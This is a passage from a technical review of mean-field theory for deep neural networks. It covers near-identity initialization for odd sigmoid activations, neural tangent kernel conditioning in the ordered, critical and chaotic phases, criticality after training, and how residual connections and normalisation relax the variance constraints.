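Crinit keeps every weight random with mean zero. Lee, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Signal Preserving Weight Initialization for Odd-Sigmoid Activations*, address the fading of signals in deep networks differently. They extend their near-identity initialization for tanh to a class of odd, bounded, increasing activation functions whose slope is continuous and decreases steadily as the input moves away from zero. The class includes tanh, erf, arctan and softsign, x/(1+|x|). It excludes the logistic function, which is not odd, and hard tanh, whose slope jumps.

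Each weight matrix is ωI + Z, where ω = 1/φ′(0), I is the identity and Z contains independent Gaussian noise of variance σ²/N. The biases are zero. Without the noise, a neuron's value x would become φ(ωx) at the next layer and slowly shrink to zero over many layers. With a multiplier above ω, it would settle at a non-zero level instead. The noise makes the effective multiplier vary, with mean ω and variance σ² for a neuron of average size.

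Lee and colleagues choose σ for a target depth L by using a chain of single neurons. With independent Gaussian multipliers, each one is negative with probability r = Φ(−ω/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. After L layers, a positive input has become negative with probability

p = ½ [1 − (1−2r)^L].

They fix p, usually at 0.3, and solve for σ:

σ = −ω / Φ⁻¹(½ [1 − (1−2p)^(1/L)]).

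For tanh this gives σ ≈ 0.50 at 20 layers, 0.38 at 100 and 0.26 at 10,000. In simulations of random networks, activations at layer 10,000 remained spread over the whole range. The theory does not determine p, so its value has to be chosen.

Under this rule, a layer multiplies the squared length of a small signal by 1 + σ²/ω² on average, which is about 1.25 for a 20-layer network and 1.15 for a 100-layer one. Small signals therefore grow, as they do at Caesar's critical point without biases. The identity part also makes the weight matrix better conditioned. At 20 layers, its squared singular values have a relative variance of 0.36, compared with 1 for a purely Gaussian matrix and 0 for an orthogonal one.

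Lee and colleagues compared their rule with the Glorot, He and orthogonal initializations, using the Adam optimizer. In networks with 20 layers of 512 neurons, their rule had the best average validation accuracy over the first five epochs in 9 of 12 combinations of activation function and dataset. For tanh on MNIST it reached 96.9%, against 96.3% for the He rule, 95.2% for orthogonal weights and 95.0% for the Glorot rule. With only 100 or 500 training images, their rule was best in 23 of 24 cases. Its lead was usually a few percentage points or less.

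The gains were far larger for functions whose slope at zero is not close to 1. With tanh(αx), for α between 0.001 and 1,000 in tenfold steps, a 20-layer network trained under the three standard rules only at α = 1, but under the new rule at every α. Mean-field theory can explain this without the near-identity matrix. Multiplying the pre-activations by α turns a tanh(αx) network into an ordinary tanh network with weight variance α²σ_w², so at α = 10 the Glorot rule is equivalent to σ_w² = 100. The standard rules do not account for the slope, but any rule that divides σ_w² by φ′(0)², as in the critical-line equations, would correct for it.

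The same substitution explains their recommended Adam learning rate, between 10⁻⁵ω and 10⁻³ω. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of gradient size, so the equivalent tanh weights move α times as far.

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues trained networks with 100 layers of 64 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images, using sums of four S-shaped functions. The new rule beat all three baselines, with and without batch normalization. The slopes at zero were again far from 1. None of these experiments included a network initialized on the critical line, so the fairest evidence for the near-identity matrix is its small lead with plain tanh.

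## What happens once training starts

The results so far, from q* to the finite-width drift, describe the weights at initialization. Training could make these results irrelevant within a few steps. How useful they remain depends on how far the weights move, and in one limit, where the weights hardly move, their usefulness can be determined exactly.

### Training with a fixed kernel

The neural tangent kernel of a very wide, suitably scaled network stays fixed during training because so many weights contribute to each output that none has to move far. This is the kernel regime. With a squared loss and small steps, the outputs Y for m training inputs obey

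dY/dt = −Θ(Y − T),

where T holds the targets and Θ is the m × m matrix of kernel values. The error along each eigenvector of Θ decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, caps the learning rate at about 2/λ_max. The slowest component therefore needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

Once signal sizes have settled, the kernel for two inputs a and b obeys

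Θ_ab^(l+1) = q_ab^(l+1) + f′(c^l) Θ_ab^l.

The covariance q_ab is the contribution of the new layer's own weights and biases. The second term is the contribution of the lower layers, multiplied by the factor that also governs the covariance of two inputs' gradients. For an input paired with itself, that factor is χ1.

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) follows this recursion to large depth. In the ordered phase, every entry of the m × m matrix tends to q*/(1−χ1). A matrix of equal entries has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the condition number grows without bound. In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries grow as χ1^l while the others stay finite, so the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity. On the critical line, the diagonal entries grow as q*l and the others as q*l/3. One eigenvalue is then (m+2)q*l/3,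 and the rest are 2q*l/3.

| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | grows at least as χ1^(−l)/l | tends to (m+2)/2 | tends to 1 |
| Largest stable learning rate | roughly constant | falls as 1/l | falls as χ1^(−l) |
| Predictions for new inputs | depend on the input at any depth | shrink as 1/l | shrink exponentially |

The middle column accounts for the best learning rates that Huang and colleagues and Pennington and colleagues measured, which fell as 1/L. Xiao and colleagues found that training in ten-layer networks broke down within a factor of two of the theoretical limit.

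### Fitting the data and predicting new inputs

With a kernel proportional to the identity, every training error decays at the same rate, but a gradient step on one image doesn't change the output for any other. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019) found the same division in *Order and Chaos* by bounding the normalised kernel. This kernel tends to 1 for all pairs of inputs in the ordered phase and to 0 for pairs of different inputs in the chaotic phase.

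The depth scale for generalisation in the chaotic phase is −1/ln(f′(c*)/χ1). In the erf network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.035, it is about 7 layers, less than half of ξ_c. The 6ξ_c rule gives the same network a maximum trainable depth of 102 layers, so a chaotic network can generalise poorly at depths well within its trainable range.

Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. At large depth, the kernel of these networks is nearly the same as that of a fully connected network. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted its training data perfectly but classified only about 10% of new images correctly, which is chance level. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth increased.

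Schoenholz and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, had found a depth limit for training in the chaotic phase too. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Xiao and colleagues trained each network at a tenth of its theoretical maximum learning rate, which in the chaotic phase shrinks by a factor of χ1 with each added layer. The earlier teams chose rates from coarse grids and used them across many settings, so their steps may have been too large for deep chaotic networks.

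Dropout in every hidden layer removes the critical line. But a single dropout layer just before the output improves the conditioning of an ordered network's kernel, and the kernel's condition number then tends to a finite value as depth grows.

### When the kernel becomes trivial

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that, for distinct inputs, the kernel converges exponentially fast with depth to a constant in both the ordered and the chaotic phase. They inferred that kernel training must fail in both. The inference doesn't hold for the chaotic phase, because their proposition leaves out the kernel's diagonal, which grows without bound and keeps the matrix well conditioned. Training can therefore succeed in that phase, but prediction fails.

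On the critical line they divided the kernel by L and showed that it approaches the two-valued kernel described above at the much slower rate log(L)/L. This limit contains almost no information about the data. They then compared two ways of learning MNIST, solving the fixed-kernel equations exactly with 10,000 training images and running ordinary SGD. The tanh networks had these test accuracies, in percent.

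| Layers | Kernel, critical | SGD, critical | Kernel, ordered | SGD, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| 30 | 97.3 | 97.9 | chance | chance |
| 300 | chance | 98.5 | chance | chance |

The ordered baseline is again extreme, with χ1 below 0.01 at (σ_b, σ_w) = (1, 0.1). The last row, at 300 layers, matters more because the fixed kernel learned nothing while SGD reached its best result, so SGD cannot have been behaving like the kernel.

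Xiao and colleagues consider the same 1/l decay slow, and use this to explain why critical networks with thousands of layers still generalise. A classifier is correct whenever the right class has the largest output, so its predictions can be small and still correct. Hayou and colleagues do not establish why their 300-layer kernel's accuracy fell to chance.

Their choice of critical point also contributed. At σ_b = 0.2, β_q is about 7, so the network was about 40 times deeper than β_q. Tamai and colleagues argue that this "curse of depth" comes from letting L/β_q go to infinity and is not an intrinsic limit of wide networks. A short calculation supports them, using β_q = L and inserting the decay of the gap into the kernel recursion. For a smooth odd function such as tanh, the kernel value for two inputs, relative to its diagonal, is about 0.98 for a starting correlation of 0.99, 0.5 for 0.6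 and 0.2 for unrelated inputs, at any large depth. So a kernel can stay informative in a very deep network if the bias variance shrinks as the depth grows.

### Learning features

In the kernel regime, the hidden layers represent each input after training almost exactly as they did before. The network only learns how to combine the features produced by its random initial weights. Practical networks adapt their hidden layers to the task, and a fixed-kernel theory leaves this out. Xiao and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to networks that are too narrow or that use large learning rates.

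How far a real network departs from the kernel regime depends on its phase. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in tanh and ReLU networks of finite width, the kernel hardly changed during training in the ordered phase, at any depth. In the chaotic phase it changed considerably, and more so in deeper networks. Close to the border between the phases, it changed more than in the ordered phase, but still only slightly. The fixed-kernel description is thus most accurate in the ordered phase, where deep networks train worst.

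*Critical Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Fischer et al., 2024) uses a Bayesian approach to connect the critical line to feature learning. It takes the distribution over random networks as a prior and conditions it on the training data, without gradient descent. At finite width, the kernel varies from one random network to the next, and the kernel can adapt more strongly to the data when these variations are larger. The variations, which infinite-width theory treats as errors to keep small, therefore allow the network to learn.

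### Whether trained networks stay critical

Only small experiments have followed the critical line through training. For *Edge-of-chaos scaling survives training in tanh networks*, a student project in an MIT statistical physics course, Jayaraman (2026) trained tanh networks with ten hidden layers of 192 neurons on 6,000 MNIST images and measured how small disturbances grew through the trained layers. Before training, with σ_b = 0.05, disturbances neither grew nor shrank at σ_w = 1.128, as mean-field theory predicts. After one epoch, the initial σ_w at which this happened had risen to about 1.32, and by the second to 1.35, where it stayed.

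During training, a network that starts exactly on the critical line becomes ordered, and one that starts somewhat chaotic becomes neutral. Jayaraman suggests that training pushes neurons further into saturation or shrinks the weights in the directions that matter. The project's claim that the result is consistent with the kernel regime is doubtful, because the growth rate would not change in that regime, and here the neutral weight variance rose by more than 40%.

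Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 trained image classifiers of many architectures. Their main measure is a Lyapunov exponent, the logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value, divided by the number of layers. It was positive for every model, so all were chaotic by this measure, and models with exponents closer to zero tended to be more accurate. The measures of criticality alone explained 32 to 50% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20% for the number of parameters and modules.

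Their exponent follows the most stretched direction, which grows even in a critical network. Lesser and Chowdhury instead use ½ ln χ1, which describes a typical small disturbance. The 100-layer Gaussian hard tanh network from the section on dynamical isometry has a largest singular value of about 17, so its exponent is 0.028 although χ1 is 1. A positive value therefore does not mean that a network is on the chaotic side of the mean-field line.

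Vock and Meisel also intervened during training on MNIST by adding a penalty, α(λ_t − λ₀)², that pulls the exponent λ₀ towards a target λ_t. Without the penalty, networks from four different initialisations all stayed at positive exponents. With it, they stayed near zero and were more accurate, and a target of 0 worked better than −0.2 or 0.2. In a separate experiment, networks that learned a long sequence of two-class tasks drifted to larger exponents and lost accuracy, and the penalty prevented both. This is better evidence than the survey of 80 models because only the loss changed. But three targets are too few to locate an optimum, so the results cannot show whether the benefit comes from criticality or from making outputs less sensitive to their inputs.

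Recurrent networks may not settle in one phase. According to the review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), an LSTM's weights gradually grow when it is trained without regularisation, and it crosses the boundary between order and chaos several times. The validation loss was lowest at the first crossing into chaos.

### Step size and the first update

The initial variance also interacts with the size of the training steps, even in a network with no depth. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, start from a linear model that has to learn a target matrix W* of rank one. With N outputs and D inputs, the initial weights have variance σ_W²/D. On unlimited Gaussian data, a step of size ε gives

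W′ = (1−ε)W + εW*.

The step shrinks the random part and adds a signal. If the signal is strong enough, one singular value separates from the random bulk, and its direction aligns with the target. This happens on the first step if ε exceeds

ε_c = 1/(1 + 1/(r^(1/4) σ_W)),  r = N/D.

For r = 0.5 and σ_W = 1, the threshold step size ε_c is 0.46. Smaller steps also succeed eventually, because each one shrinks the bulk. At ε = 0.1, the signal emerges after about six steps. The error oscillates above ε = 1 and diverges above ε = 2. Since ε_c approaches 1 as σ_W grows, large initial weights leave almost no step size that brings out the signal in one step without making the error oscillate.

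For tanh, they pass the outputs of both the target and the learner through the function, again with a single layer. Two averages then rescale the step:

W′ ≈ (1 − μ₂ε)W + μ₁εW*,

with μ₁ = E[φ′(h)] and μ₂ = E[φ′(h)² + φ(h)φ″(h)] for h of variance σ_W². The second average is the one that sets how fast signal sizes settle in a deep network. Both shrink as neurons saturate, so the threshold rises. With the erf function used earlier, which has the same slope at zero, the formulas give a threshold of 1.07 at σ_W = 1 and 3.9 at σ_W = 2. The linear model's thresholds are 0.46 and 0.63.

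In simulations with tanh, the boundaries calculated for the first step still separated successful from unsuccessful settings after 75 steps, although the successful region had by then spread to smaller step sizes. Park and colleagues found a similar map for a ReLU network with one hidden layer that estimated people's ages from photographs. They describe their diagram as extending the edge of chaos in time. The link is an analogy for now, because their tanh calculation has no depth over which a signal could be lost.

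Their picture suggests why the measurements on trained networks seem to conflict. If training shrinks the random bulk of a weight matrix while a few directions grow, a random disturbance will shrink more than before, as Jayaraman found, but the most stretched direction can still expand, as Vock and Meisel found. Nobody has yet measured both quantities in the same networks.

### Why residual connections relax the constraint

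A residual layer adds its output to its input, z^l = z^(l−1) + Wφ(z^(l−1)) + b. The new weights have mean zero, so the cross terms average out, and

q^l = q^(l−1) + σ_w² E[φ²] + σ_b².

In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the mean squared error signal by 1 + σ_w² E[φ′²]. This factor is never below 1, so gradients cannot vanish on average. The mean squared distance between two inputs cannot shrink either. However, gradients can still explode. With ReLU, the factor is 1 + σ_w²/2 at every layer, so when σ_w² = 1 the mean squared gradient grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ over 100 layers.

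Sigmoidal functions behave better in residual networks because they saturate. Each layer adds at most σ_w² + σ_b² to the signal variance, which grows about linearly with depth. The activation function's mean squared slope at layer l then falls as 1/√l, so the logarithm of the gradient grows only as √L over L layers. For the erf function with σ_w² = 1, no biases and an input variance of 1, the squared gradient grows about 50,000-fold over 100 layers. Hayou and colleagues credit a 2017 analysis by Yang and Schoenholz with the finding that residual networks "live" on the edge of chaos.

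Multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/√L limits the growth. At any depth and for any weight variance, the squared gradient then grows by less than a factor of e^(σ_w²) in total, and the signal variance of a tanh network increases by at most σ_w² + σ_b², so the network doesn't need to be initialized on a critical line.

Hayou and colleagues trained 300-layer residual networks to about 98% accuracy on MNIST, even from the extreme ordered setting at which plain networks stayed at chance. They also found that scaling layer l by 1/√l raised the accuracy of a 104-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 47.0% to 56.4% after 10 epochs, and from 74.8% to 76.1% after 160. They do not claim that the kernel theory explains the gain. According to Xiao and colleagues, residual connections do not improve the kernel's condition number, so they solve the problem of gradient size but not the imbalance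 between eigenvalues.

### What normalisation adds

Layer normalisation gives the signal for each input a fixed size, whatever the weight variance, but it does not set χ1 to 1. Jacot and colleagues show that, in wide networks, normalising after the activation function is equivalent to centring φ and rescaling it to unit variance. As in Deep Kernel Shaping, centring pushes the mean squared slope above 1, so with small enough biases the network is chaotic. For erf the mean squared slope is 1.17, which multiplies the squared gradient by about 3,000 over 50 plain layers. Normalising before the activation function has no effect in their setting, where signals already have a constant size.

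On the critical line, the imbalance among the kernel's eigenvalues comes entirely from one direction, in which all training outputs move together. Jacot and colleagues prove that a single batch normalisation after the last activation function reduces the kernel's component in that direction to a small constant set by the biases. Without batch normalisation, this component grows with the number of training examples in a strongly ordered network.

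### Networks that have both

Residual connections and normalisation together make the starting variances almost irrelevant. Suppose each layer normalises its input, applies φ and random weights, and adds the result to the running signal. Every layer adds the same variance, v = σ_w² E[φ(Z)²], so the signal variance is about vl at layer l. Normalisation divides by the square root of that, and the squared gradient's factor becomes

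1 + σ_w² E[φ′(Z)²]/(vl) = 1 + ρ/l,  ρ = E[φ′(Z)²]/E[φ(Z)²].

For erf, ρ is again 1.17, so squared distances grow as L^1.17 while the squared signal grows as L. Relative to the signal, a small squared distance grows by a factor of only about 2.2 over 100 layers. This holds for any σ_w² because the weight variance cancels, so the network starts close to critical without any tuning.

For such networks, practitioners can use mean-field theory to work out how large each layer's contribution should be, how the learning rate should change with depth, and what must replace normalisation if they remove it. The shaped activation functions of Martens and colleagues and the recent transformers without normalisation are attempts at such a replacement. Mean-field theory is no longer useful for finding which variances to avoid.

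Evidence on what training does to networks of this kind is scarce. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models with residual connections. For each layer, it estimates how much more the most stretched direction grows than the signal itself. Training increased this stretching in every layer. In the 70-million-parameter model, the average across layers rose from 0.87 to about 1.1. From step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, it stayed between 1.11 and 1.18, though the values for individual layers kept changing.
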